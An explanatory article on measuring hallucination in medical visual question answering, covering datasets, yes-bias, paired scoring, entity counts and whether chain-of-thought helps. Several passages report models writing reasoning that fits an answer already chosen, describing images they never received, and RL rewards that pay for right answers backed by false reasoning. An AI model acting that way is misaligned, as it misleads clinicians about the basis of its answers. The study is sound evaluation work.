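# Hallucination rates in medical visual question answering: how they are measured and whether chain-of-thought reasoning lowers them

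## Medical image questions, hallucination and chain of thought

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) means answering questions about clinical images such as X-rays, CT slices or photographs of tissue under the microscope. The systems now used for it are mostly vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. Their answers are fluent but sometimes describe things that are not in the image. A model may report a collapsed lung on a normal X-ray, or give the right diagnosis but cite as evidence a shadow that no radiologist can find. Researchers call such statements hallucinations. It is hard to measure how often they occur, and equally hard to tell whether they become rarer with chain of thought (CoT), a popular remedy in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

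A medical VQA item has an image, a question and a reference answer, against which a person or a program grades the model's reply. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) defines a closed-ended question as one that allows only yes, no or some other limited choice ("Is the mass on the left or right?"). Open-ended questions have no such limit and are harder to grade because they may have several correct answers. For example, Lau and colleagues gave a model full marks for answering "right lung" when the question was where a lesion is, even if the reference answer was "right upper lobe". They gave the same answer half marks when the question was which lobe the lesion is in.

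Inside a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, roughly one for each patch of the picture. A projection layer converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model takes them in together with the tokens of the question and produces an answer one token at a time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-VQA*, trained a model of this sort by minimising

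*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *I*, *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ₜ₋₁)

where *I* is the image, *q* the question and *a*ₜ the *t*-th token of the reference answer. The sum falls whenever the correct token becomes more probable. It falls just as far if the model gets that probability from the wording of the question as if it gets it from the image, and much of the trouble with these systems starts there.

### The four datasets

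Four public datasets supply a large share of the test questions. The sizes below are those in the papers that introduced them.

| Dataset | Images | Question–answer pairs | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 315 | 3,515 | Open and closed |
| SLAKE | 642 | 14,028, in English and Chinese | Open and closed |
| PathVQA | 4,998 | 32,799 | About half yes/no, the rest open |
| PMC-VQA | 149,075 | 226,946 | Four options, also usable as open questions |

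VQA-RAD is the smallest dataset and the one that relied most on manual work. Lau and colleagues took its images from MedPix, an open archive of radiology teaching cases, using one image per patient and nearly equal numbers of heads, chests and abdomens. Fifteen clinical trainees wrote questions as if asking a colleague, then answered them with access to a caption that gave some of the findings. They also reworded one another's questions, either freely or by filling in a template, and only 1,515 of the questions are originals. Agreement between pairs of trainees averaged 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the reference answers contain some errors.

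For the test set, Lau and colleagues drew 300 original questions at random, added 151 paraphrases and left everything else for training. Because they drew questions rather than images, a model can train on one question about an X-ray and then be tested on another about the same X-ray, which weakens the test. *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) cites data leakage as its reason for using a different split.

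*SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) uses CT, MRI and X-ray images from three open collections. Doctors chose questions from a list of candidates and could amend or rewrite them. Some questions need only the image, while others, such as what the function of the rightmost organ is, also need a medical fact that no scan contains. To keep models from scoring well by guessing the most common answer, Liu and colleagues asked "Is this a study of the abdomen?" equally often about abdominal and other images. They also split the data by image, which avoids the leak in VQA-RAD. Studies that use only the English part have about half the advertised total, or 7,033 question-answer pairs by the count in *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning*.

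PathVQA (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is a pathology dataset with questions generated by software. The team extracted images and captions from two textbooks and an online library, then used grammatical rules to turn each caption into questions. They proofread all the questions, but some are still odd ("what of the affected bowel wall and thrombosed vessels does microscopy show?"). The software created questions with the answer "no" by replacing a phrase in a "yes" question with a phrase from another caption. A "no" therefore means that the image's caption does not mention the finding, which is weaker evidence than a pathologist ruling it out from the slide.

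PMC-VQA is far larger, and ChatGPT wrote its questions. Zhang and colleagues gave it the captions of figures from open-access medical papers, without the figures, and asked for five four-option questions on each. This produced about 1.5 million question-answer pairs. Many could be answered without the image, so the team trained a text-only model to answer them, ran it five times on each question with the options shuffled, and removed any question it got right at least three times. A second filter removed questions that depend on facts found only in the caption, such as the number of patients in a study. This filter was right about 82% of the time, so some of these questions will have remained. A further 2,000 test questions were checked by hand.

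Later papers often misquote these figures. *LaPA* (2024) gives 3,064 pairs for VQA-RAD, a count that excludes the 451 test questions. Even PathVQA's creators describe their dataset inconsistently. *Pathological Visual Question Answering* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives 32,795 pairs and says medical professionals verified them, while their earlier paper mentions only manual proofreading.

### Wrong answers and hallucinated statements

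Definitions of hallucination range from broad to strict. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, count any misleading medical content. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, count only coherent output that neither the image nor the patient's clinical context supports. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) separates faithfulness errors, which conflict with the image, from factuality errors, which conflict with established knowledge. Mislabeling the liver on a scan as the spleen is a faithfulness error, while identifying it correctly but misstating its function is a factuality error.

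A workable definition of a hallucination in answers to image questions is a statement that the image or the reference standard does not support. The definition includes the reference standard because graders seldom have a radiologist reread every scan. They compare the model's output with a caption, a report or a list of labels, so a true remark about something the caption left out may count as a hallucination.

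A hallucination rate is the share of answers, whole responses, individual findings or reasoning stages that graders judge to be hallucinated. Published rates range from under 10% to over 90%, partly because studies count different units.

An invented example shows why wrong answers and hallucinated statements need to be counted separately. A chest X-ray has fluid around the base of the left lung (a pleural effusion) and no other abnormality. The question is whether there is a pleural effusion, and the reference answer is yes.

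| Model's reply | Final answer | Account of the image |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The angle between the right lung and the diaphragm is blunted." | Right | Invented: the right side is clear |
| "No. The lower left chest is white and the angle there is blunted, but this is old scarring." | Wrong | True as a description, misread as scarring |
| "Yes, on the left. There is also a fractured rib." | Right | True about the fluid; the fracture is a fabrication |

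A grader who marks only the final answer passes both replies that contain something false about the image and fails the one that describes it accurately, whereas a grader who checks the described findings would do the reverse. In *MedHallTune*, Yan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of existing medical VQA datasets, noting that a mark for the final answer does not show whether an error came from a non-existent object, a wrong attribute of a real one or distorted medical knowledge.

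The broken rib is a fabrication, a report of a finding that is absent. The "No" in the table is an omission, a failure to report a finding that is present, in this case the fluid. Both errors can harm patients. Wang and Li (2026) point out in *HalluCXR* that a fabricated pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) could lead to a needless chest tube, while an omitted effusion could delay drainage.

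Omissions and fabrications may also have different causes. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied everyday photographs. In one, a person holds a spoon, and the model answered that there was no spoon even though its attention maps highlighted the right spot. In another, which showed a toilet, the model also reported a sink that wasn't there, presumably because the two often appear together in its training images. When Si and colleagues applied an established method for reducing hallucination, omissions fell but fabrications rose. That experiment used one model and no medical images, so the result may not carry over to radiology. Still, it is a good reason to distrust any single rate that combines the two errors, especially since a model can avoid fabricating findings by reporting none.

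### Answers that do not come from the evidence

The toilet and the sink illustrate a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a regularity in the data that predicts the answer without being evidence for it. Many such shortcuts are possible in medicine. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. If most of the pneumothorax images in a training set were taken after treatment, a model can do well by answering "yes" whenever the image shows a tube. But it will fail on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

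Some shortcuts are in the text instead. In PMC-VQA, the correct option is B for 31% of the questions and D for 16%, so always choosing B beats chance. Patterns like this that come from how a benchmark was built are called dataset artefacts. Other textual cues are stronger. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that models can answer many benchmark questions without an image.

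An answer or statement is visually grounded if it depends on what the image shows. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser definition of perceptual grounding, which requires only that the generated content correspond to objects in the image. A lucky guess meets that definition because it matches the image without depending on it. Dependence is a stricter requirement, but it does not ensure that the model uses the right part of the image. The model that relies on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax, for example, uses the wrong part. Removing the whole image would expose a model that always picks B, but exposing one that relies on drains would require removing only the drain or only the pneumothorax.

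### Three things called reasoning

Papers use "reasoning" for at least three different procedures, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

CoT prompting changes only the instruction, not the model's parameters. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with direct answering, in which the model gives its final answer without writing out its reasoning first. The direct prompt was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The CoT prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

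CoT fine-tuning changes the model's parameters through supervised training on examples that contain written reasoning as well as the answer, so the model learns to produce similar text. The quality of the reasoning in the examples depends on who or what wrote it. If another language model wrote it from a caption, the fine-tuned model learns to write as if it had examined the image, even when neither model has.

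Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, so it does not need example reasoning. A program checks each final answer against the reference, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, including their reasoning. Closed questions suit this method because a program can grade them. The basic reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is true, so the reply about the blunted right lung would earn the same reward as a correct description of the left.

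The hope behind all three is that a model that has to describe the image before it answers may make more use of the image, and that its later tokens can build on the description. Unlike a bare "yes", the text also gives a doctor something to check against the X-ray. A statement such as "the left angle is blunted" takes a few seconds to confirm or reject. Kim and colleagues found that CoT prompting can reduce hallucination on medical questions without images. This is somewhat encouraging, but those questions already give the facts of the case in words.

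When a question includes an image, the model has to put the image into words itself, and Wu and colleagues see this step as the risk. They divide the process into three stages. The model converts the image into visual tokens, describes their content in words, and then reasons from those words. At the second stage, it may describe subtle findings vaguely or wrongly. It then relies increasingly on its own text and less on the visual tokens, so an early mistake can spread instead of being corrected. This is their interpretation of how CoT fails, and the three-stage description does not prove it.

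Length alone can make a description more likely to contain a false statement. If each statement had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the rest, a description with ten statements would be entirely true only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Real statements are not independent, and Gu, Yin and colleagues (2024) suspected in *MedVH* that this makes the problem worse, because one medical term can lead a model to add others that often occur with it, and a longer answer gives more chances for this to happen.

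Another worry is that the model may write its reasoning to fit an answer it has already reached. Asadi and colleagues saw something close to this when they withheld the images. The models seldom mentioned the cues they were presumably using, and instead described an image from which the chosen answer would follow. These descriptions looked no different from those the models wrote when given real images.

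Which of these worries is correct affects whether better descriptions would improve the answers. They should if an early error in the description misleads the model, because the written steps then influence the answer. If the model instead writes the steps to fit its answer, improving them would make the explanation more convincing without changing the answer, and a doctor who checked every step still wouldn't know why the model gave that answer.

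## Tests with fixed answers: yes/no and multiple-choice questions

Questions with only a few permitted answers are the easiest to grade, because a program can compare the model's choice with the reference answer and nobody has to decide whether "right lung" is close enough to "right upper lobe". In yes/no questions about findings, a wrong "yes" is a fabrication and a wrong "no" is an omission. The hallucination rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong.

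Many studies report only accuracy and count every wrong answer as a hallucination. *MedHEval* (Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to assemble 9,197 closed questions about the content of medical images. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, answered 79.4% of the chest X-ray questions correctly, so its hallucination rate by this measure was 20.6%. Its accuracy was 88.0% on anatomy but only 59.5% on measurements, so a different mix of questions would have given a different rate. The share of questions whose correct answer is yes affects the rate even more, because some models answer yes to almost every question.

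### POPE and the habit of saying yes

Most of these tests are based on POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced for everyday photographs. Researchers had been counting the invented objects in captions, but the counts depended heavily on the prompt. When researchers asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of invented objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. POPE instead uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of its 500 photographs has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not.

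The absent objects come in three levels of difficulty. In the random setting, the software picks any absent object. In the popular setting, it picks the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection, and in the adversarial setting, it picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, fell from 88.7% to 81.4% to 74.4% across these settings. As in the example of the toilet and the sink, the model wrongly reports objects that usually appear with the ones in the photograph.

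Three of the five models answered yes to at least 95% of the questions. One of them, MultiModal-GPT, answered yes to every question in the two harder settings and scored exactly 50%. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports that this yes-bias has since appeared in many kinds of binary tasks. Researchers often attribute it to unbalanced training data, but the evidence for that is tentative.

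POPE no longer separates good models well. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) describes it as "near-ceiling", and errors in its labels can now change the rankings. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel the photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% debatable, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. With the corrected labels, the top model of 17 dropped to tenth. Annotators had searched these photographs exhaustively for 80 kinds of object, whereas medical labels often come from captions or reports.

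### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 questions about whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding. The correct answer is yes for 80 of them, and a model answers yes to all 100. Its accuracy is 80%. Its sensitivity, the share of present findings for which it answers yes, is 80 out of 80, or 100%. Its specificity, the share of absent findings for which it answers no, is 0 out of 20, or 0%. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, is 50%.

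A paired score matches a question about a present finding with one about an absent finding in the same image, and the model earns credit only if it answers both correctly. The 20 "no" questions allow 20 pairs, and the model gets one answer wrong in each, so it scores 0%.

The table compares this model with a coin toss and with a model that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question. The last row is the F1 score, POPE's main measure, which combines sensitivity with the share of "yes" answers that are correct.

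| Measure | Always yes | Coin toss | 80% right on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Paired score | 0% | 25% | 64% |
| F1 | 89% | 62% | 86% |

(The paired scores for the coin toss and the third model assume that the two answers in a pair are independent.)

Accuracy does not distinguish the model that always says yes from the useful one, and F1 is higher for the always-yes model. Its specificity of zero reveals the bias. Its balanced accuracy of 50% shows that its answers carry no information, but does not distinguish it from a coin toss. Of the measures that use both kinds of question, only the paired score is lower for the biased model than for the coin toss. A model that gives partly informative answers can therefore also get a very low paired score if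 it leans heavily towards one answer, so the score is best read alongside sensitivity and specificity.

Real models come close to the first column. On a test by Wang and Li in which 79% of the answers were yes, LLaVA-NeXT had a hallucination rate of only 20.9% but a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, gave only yes answers. It therefore scored 59.7% on questions about whether a finding was present, but its balanced accuracy was also 50.0%. Mistral-Small-4-119B had the opposite bias, answering yes to only 8.4% of the same questions.

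Small tests add a further problem. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 20 errors in 100 questions, this gives 20% ± 8 points, or 12% to 28%. A second model with 28 errors on another 100 questions would not be clearly worse. Specificity is less certain because only 20 of the questions have the answer no. A model that gets 16 of them right has a specificity of 80%, with an interval from about 58% to 92%. This interval uses Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. The simple formula would give the model with 0 out of 20 an interval of zero width. Both methods assume that questions are independent, but questions about the same patient are not. Lotfinia and colleagues allow for this by resampling patients instead of questions when they compute their intervals.

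### ProbMed: credit only for both answers

In *Worse than Random?*, Yan, He and colleagues (2025) applied paired scoring to medical images. Their dataset, ProbMed, has 57,132 questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. GPT-4 extracted the findings and their positions from captions. For some of the chest X-rays, a program calculated the positions from boxes marking the abnormality. Software then wrote a question about each true item and paired it with an adversarial question about an invented one. For example, if a brain scan shows a lesion in the right temporal lobe, the adversarial question may place it in the right thalamus.

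The software chose the invented items at random, which makes them closer to POPE's easiest setting than to its hardest. Two medical experts checked 1,090 of the questions and answers and judged 97.8% correct, so gaps in the captions seem to have caused few errors.

LLaVA-Med-v1.5 answered 68.41% of individual questions correctly, but it got both questions right in 40.19% of pairs, a drop of 28.22 percentage points. GPT-4o fell by 20.71 points, from 76.31% to 55.60%. The mean drop across twelve models was 27.78 points, and LLaVA-v1 had the largest drop, at 36.51 points.

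These drops look alarming, but part of them is arithmetic. Even a coin toss falls by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. The correct answers to a pair are one yes and one no, so a model that gets exactly one right has either given the same answer twice or declined to answer one of the questions. The drop is half the share of such pairs. By that reckoning, GPT-4o failed to separate the true item from the invented one in roughly 41% of pairs, and LLaVA-Med-v1.5 in roughly 56%. (Some ProbMed questions have no partner, so these figures are approximate.)

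The results by type of question show where the trouble lies.

| | Type of scan | Organ | Any abnormality | Finding | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 68.1% | 61.8% | 29.3% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5 | 56.1% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 11.7% | 40.2% |
| LLaVA-v1 | 25.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 19.3% |

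The question about whether there is any abnormality and the question about findings in a normal image have no partner, so random choice scores above 25% in those columns. Random choice also scores 36.5% for position, which is puzzling because every position question has a partner.

GPT-4o scores below the random baseline on findings and positions, though it seems to get some information from the images. On chest X-rays, it answered 60% of the individual position questions correctly but only 22% of the pairs, which suggests that it also tends to give both questions in a pair the same answer. LLaVA-v1 is the extreme case, with 50.0% on abnormality and near-zero scores on findings and positions, which is what a model would get if it gave every question the same answer.

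Because a paired score does not distinguish fabrications from omissions, Yan, He and colleagues broke down the errors of two models, counting only images on which the model had passed the easier questions. GPT-4V denied a real finding in 52% of its errors about findings, accepted an invented one in 42%, and refused to answer in the rest. Gemini Pro accepted a false position in 77% of its errors about position.

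### ProbMed's chain-of-thought condition

Yan, He and colleagues also tested whether describing the image first would help. In their CoT condition, a model wrote a description of the image and then received the question again with that description added. Accuracy rose by an average of 6.51 points across six models. LLaVA-Med-v1.5 rose from 40.19% to 54.55%, almost level with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.55 points, which the team suggests may be because it already reasoned internally.

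In another condition, GPT-4o wrote the image descriptions for the other models. This raised the open models' accuracy by 9.44 points on average, and Yan, He and colleagues conclude that poor visual understanding is a major limitation of these models. That is plausible, since better descriptions produced better answers. The result is weaker evidence that reasoning itself helps, because the gain came from a stronger model's reading of the image. GPT-4o also did worse when it used its own descriptions, so writing a description did not help every model.

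The experiment did not measure how many false statements the descriptions contained, so their hallucination rate could have risen while the score improved.

### Wrong images, missing options and false premises

Multiple-choice tests can include an option for rejecting the question or the other answers. In MedVH, Gu and colleagues built three tests of this kind from questions about chest X-rays. The first replaces the X-ray with an unrelated image, such as a retina or an X-ray of another organ, and the correct option is that the question does not suit the image. The second replaces the correct answer with "None of the above". The third uses questions with a false premise, such as where an effusion is when there is none, and the correct option is that the premise is false.

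GPT-4V detected 97.8% of the wrong images but only 35.6% of the false premises, and it chose "None of the above" correctly 24.4% of the time. The 97.8% is less impressive than it looks because telling a retina from a chest takes little medical knowledge. CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays, did better than GPT-4V on ordinary questions but detected only 15.4% of the wrong images.

The correct response in these tests is always to reject, so, as with yes-bias, a model can score well out of habit. LLaVA scored 47.8% on "None of the above", the highest of the six models, and Gu and colleagues attribute this to a habit of choosing that option. When they used the same words for the rejecting option in the other two tests, LLaVA's scores rose sharply there too. They therefore combine accuracy on each test with accuracy on ordinary questions in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either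 is low. Both accuracies are needed because a model can reject wrong answers without distinguishing them from right ones. In another MedVH task, MiniGPT disagreed with 93.8% of the wrong answers that the researchers suggested to it, but also with 95.0% of the right ones.

*Hallucination Benchmark in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Kim and Wu, 2024) used a similar design with 542 nonsensical questions, 1,000 questions with "None of the above" as the answer and 817 questions with swapped images. For the nonsensical questions and swapped images, the right choice was "I do not know". GPT-4-turbo-vision averaged 63.2% over the three sets, and LLaVA-v1.5-13B averaged 55.4%.

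Scores depended heavily on the prompt. LLaVA-v1.5-13B averaged 8.5% when told to give only one token. It reached 55.4% when the prompt asked for the option's letter and told it not to share false information if it did not know the answer, an instruction that is close to a hint. The medical model LLaVA-Med scored 0.2% on the nonsensical questions, but 538 of its 542 replies were not one of the options. Wu, Kim and Wu allowed one token of output and counted such replies as wrong, so that score mostly measures a failure to follow the format.

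The test designs remain useful, but the model scores are out of date. In late 2025, the newest models on ProbMed's public leaderboard, on eric-ai-lab's *ProbMed* page, were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Lotfinia and colleagues give more recent results for open-weight models, including Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B. On a balanced set of 200 chest X-ray cases, the systems they tested scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, while two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%.

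Newer tests also measure narrower faults. *Med-R2* (2026) balances its types of adversarial question so that a model's preference for one type cannot raise its total score. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) adds negated options such as "no pneumothorax" to multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Several models could pick the right finding from a list of positive options but chose the negated option when it was added, even though the finding was present. CoT prompting did not reliably fix this.

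### What a correct "no" leaves open

Suppose a model correctly says that an X-ray shows no rib fracture. It may have based its answer on the ribs in the image, or it may have said no because fractures are uncommon in its training data. A test that never changes the image cannot distinguish these two cases.

A model that always gives the same answer cannot get a good balanced accuracy or paired score, but one that answers from the wording of the question could in principle. The two questions in a ProbMed pair name different things, so a model that has learned which findings are common in brain scans could often pick the likelier one without the scan.

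Asking the same question about images with and without a finding keeps a model from scoring well on the text alone. For each of 13 findings, Lotfinia and colleagues used 50 X-rays with the finding and 50 without it. A language model that received only the text could not distinguish the two groups, and its balanced accuracy on questions about the presence of findings was 49.4%. The same model, also without the X-rays, scored 91.8% in another part of the test, where every finding was present.

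Even a good score on matched questions shows only that the answers depend on something in the images, which could be a chest drain rather than the pneumothorax. To find out what a particular answer depends on, researchers have to change that image and ask the question again.

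## Scoring free-text answers: keyword matching, entity counts and judge models

When a model answers in sentences, a grader must decide which statements to check, what to check them against and what to divide the errors by. Each of these choices can greatly change the measured hallucination rate.

In a hypothetical example, the reference report for a chest X-ray lists a left pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. A model writes, "There is a left pleural effusion with consolidation. There is no pneumothorax. The heart is normal in size." The answer is correct about the effusion and the absence of pneumothorax, but it adds a consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus instead of air) that isn't there and wrongly describes the heart as normal in size.

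The oldest way to grade a free-text answer is to count the words it shares with the reference, but this works badly. In one example from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a photograph shows a woman talking on a phone. A caption that put her on a non-existent bench scored 0.87 on a standard similarity measure, while a caption without the bench scored 0.54. Short answers can also be marked wrong because of punctuation. In *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the correct answer "Lung." scored zero on two such measures because the full stop kept it from matching "lung".

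### Counting entities

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed counting objects instead of words. Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), has two versions:

CHAIR per entity = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per response = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

The caption with the bench mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, so its per-entity score is 1/3. It counts as hallucinated under the per-response version.

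A program searches the generated text for 80 kinds of object, using a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person) and a rule that stops a hot dog from counting as a dog. It then checks the objects it finds against the photograph's labels and human-written captions. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of these sources, the measured hallucination rate rose because some correct mentions were counted as hallucinations. Medical studies often have only one source, the radiologist's report.

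For the models tested in 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, and between 5.4% and 12.9% of object mentions were invented. The two ranges are fairly close because each caption was one short sentence. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the same formulas to descriptions of up to 512 tokens. A description that long can be right about twenty objects and wrong about one, and the per-response formula still counts it as hallucinated.

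Chang and colleagues adapted the per-entity version to chest X-ray reports:

CHAIR = |*G* − *S*| / |*G*|

*G* is the set of findings in the model's report, and *S* is the set in the radiologist's report. A program called CheXbert extracts both sets. For the invented reply, *G* contains the effusion and the consolidation, and *S* contains the effusion and the enlarged heart, so CHAIR is 1/2.

CHAIR ignores omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues left them out because nobody expects a caption to list everything in the picture. A radiology report, however, should include the important findings, and a model could get a low CHAIR score by writing very little. Chang and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of the radiologist's findings that the model mentions. They tested eleven models on 490 X-rays. The table shows six of those models, along with MedQwen, a later model that Nejati Manzari,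 Asgariandehkordi and colleagues scored in the same way in *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026).

| Model | CHAIR (lower is better) | Recall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQwen | 6.2% | 37.2% |
| CheXagent | 6.9% | 33.9% |
| RadFM | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.0% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-Med | 20.9% | 25.2% |

The larger LLaVA-NeXT scores slightly better on CHAIR than the smaller one, but it mentions far fewer of the real findings. MedQwen leads on both measures, so its low CHAIR score doesn't come from mentioning fewer findings. It still misses more than 60% of the real findings.

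A result on fixed answers may not carry over to free text. Chang and colleagues tried PAI, a method that strengthens a model's attention to the image, on LLaVA-Med. Its accuracy on closed questions about chest X-rays rose from 69.8% to 72.6%. In reports, the model named more findings, both real and invented, so its recall rose but its CHAIR score worsened from 20.9% to 27.3%.

Entity counts also appear in work on written reasoning, such as MedCausalX, while ClinHallu calculates a separate rate for each stage of the reasoning.

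### Grading by severity

CHAIR gives the same weight to an invented pneumothorax and an invented trace of fluid. The Med-HallMark benchmark, which Chen and colleagues built with doctors' help, instead grades errors by how much they could affect a diagnosis.

| Category | Typical error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Wrong organ, or disease invented on a normal image | 0.0 |
| Critical | Extra lesion invented on an abnormal image, or a finding left out | 0.2 |
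| Attribute | Wrong size, shape, location or number | 0.4 |
| Prompt-induced | Error that a misleading question provoked | 0.6 |
| Minor | Wrong type of scan | 0.8 |
| Correct statement | None | 1.0 |

A short answer gets one score, and a report gets the average over its sentences. In the invented reply, the first sentence scores 0.2 because of the consolidation, and the second scores 1.0. Yan and colleagues object in *MedHallTune* that the categories are too subjective, and the third sentence seems to be an example. It could count as an attribute error (the wrong size), which makes the average 0.53, or as a critical error (a missed finding), which makes it 0.47.

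Averaging sentence scores can hide a serious error. A report with one catastrophic sentence and four correct ones scores 0.8, the same as a report with five minor errors. Vague sentences also raise the score. MiniGPT-4 answered only 9% of the benchmark's questions correctly, yet its reports scored 0.88, the highest of any model. Chen and colleagues explain that they count true but useless sentences as correct, such as a statement that the ribs, lungs and heart are clearly visible. The definition of a critical error includes omissions, but the average covers only the sentences a model wrote, so a missing sentence isn't penalized.

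Doctors labelled the answers in the benchmark. To grade new answers, Chen and colleagues trained a VLM that also receives the image, the question and the reference. In a test on 300 human-labelled outputs, its accuracy on the correct statements was 70.5%, so it seems to have labelled about 30% of them as some type of hallucination.

### HalluCXR

Wang and Li graded free-text answers with both keyword matching and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output), and published enough detail for readers to check both methods. Their benchmark, HalluCXR, uses 856 frontal chest X-rays from 220 patients in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of X-rays with radiologists' reports. Of the 856 X-rays, 153 have no labelled abnormality, 212 have one, 241 have two or three, and 250 have at least four.

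Each of six models received three separate requests about each of the 856 X-rays: to describe all visible findings, to determine whether a particular finding was present, and to give a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain what the image shows). This produced 856 × 6 × 3 = 15,408 outputs.

The keyword matcher searches each output for 12 kinds of finding and ignores any that follow a negation such as "no evidence of". Otherwise, a report that ruled out ten diseases would be scored as if it had diagnosed all ten. The matcher then compares the remaining findings with the labels for that X-ray and counts the whole output as hallucinated if even one finding is fabricated or omitted.

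In the invented reply, the matcher would find one fabrication (the consolidation) and one omission (the enlarged heart). If the reply had put the effusion on the wrong side, the matcher would not detect the error, because it checks only whether a finding is present.

| Model | All outputs | Targeted question | Description | Differential diagnosis | Severe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 79.1% | 36.4% |
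| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 20.9% | 81.7% | 98.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 29.8% | 86.9% | 96.5% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 20.8% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 33.9% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 65.0% | 83.2% | 98.8% | 80.2% |

The first four columns of figures come from the keyword matcher. The last column comes from the judge model, except for GPT-5.1's figure, which comes from the matcher. BiomedCLIP does not write text. It compares the image with the name of each finding and lists those that match well enough, so its descriptions and differential diagnoses are identical.

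### How the task changes the rate

On the same X-rays, Gemini 3 Flash hallucinated in 20.8% of its answers to targeted questions and in 97.2% of its differential diagnoses. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often it misreads an image.

A bias towards answering yes does much to explain Gemini 3 Flash's lower hallucination rate. The same bias made LLaVA-NeXT look better on these questions, because the correct answer to 79% of them was yes. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy was only 52.7%, close to chance. GPT-5.1 had the best balanced accuracy, 74.2%, but a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Flash, at 29.8%. Qwen2-VL was biased towards answering no. It recognised only 20.8% of the findings that were present, and the findings it missed account for nearly all of its 65.0% hallucination rate.

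The request for a differential diagnosis partly explains the higher figure. A sensible differential for a hazy patch on the lung might include pneumonia, fluid and partial collapse, even if only one is present. A matcher that excludes only negated terms counts the other two as fabrications, although the model was asked to list possibilities. Wang and Li acknowledge that the request may encourage speculation, particularly on normal images.

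A targeted question also gives the model only one chance to make a mistake, while an open description gives it 12, one for each finding. If a model had a 20.8% chance of error on each finding, independently of the rest, its chance of at least one error in 12 would be 1 − 0.792¹² ≈ 94%, close to Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 95.7% on descriptions. Real errors are not independent, and the targeted questions were mostly about findings that were present, so the agreement may be a coincidence. But the calculation shows that a 75-point gap can arise even if the model reads the image equally well in both cases.

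The overall rates, which range from 61.9% to 82.3%, are averages that weight the three requests equally. Without the differential diagnoses, Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate would fall from 71.2% to about 58%.

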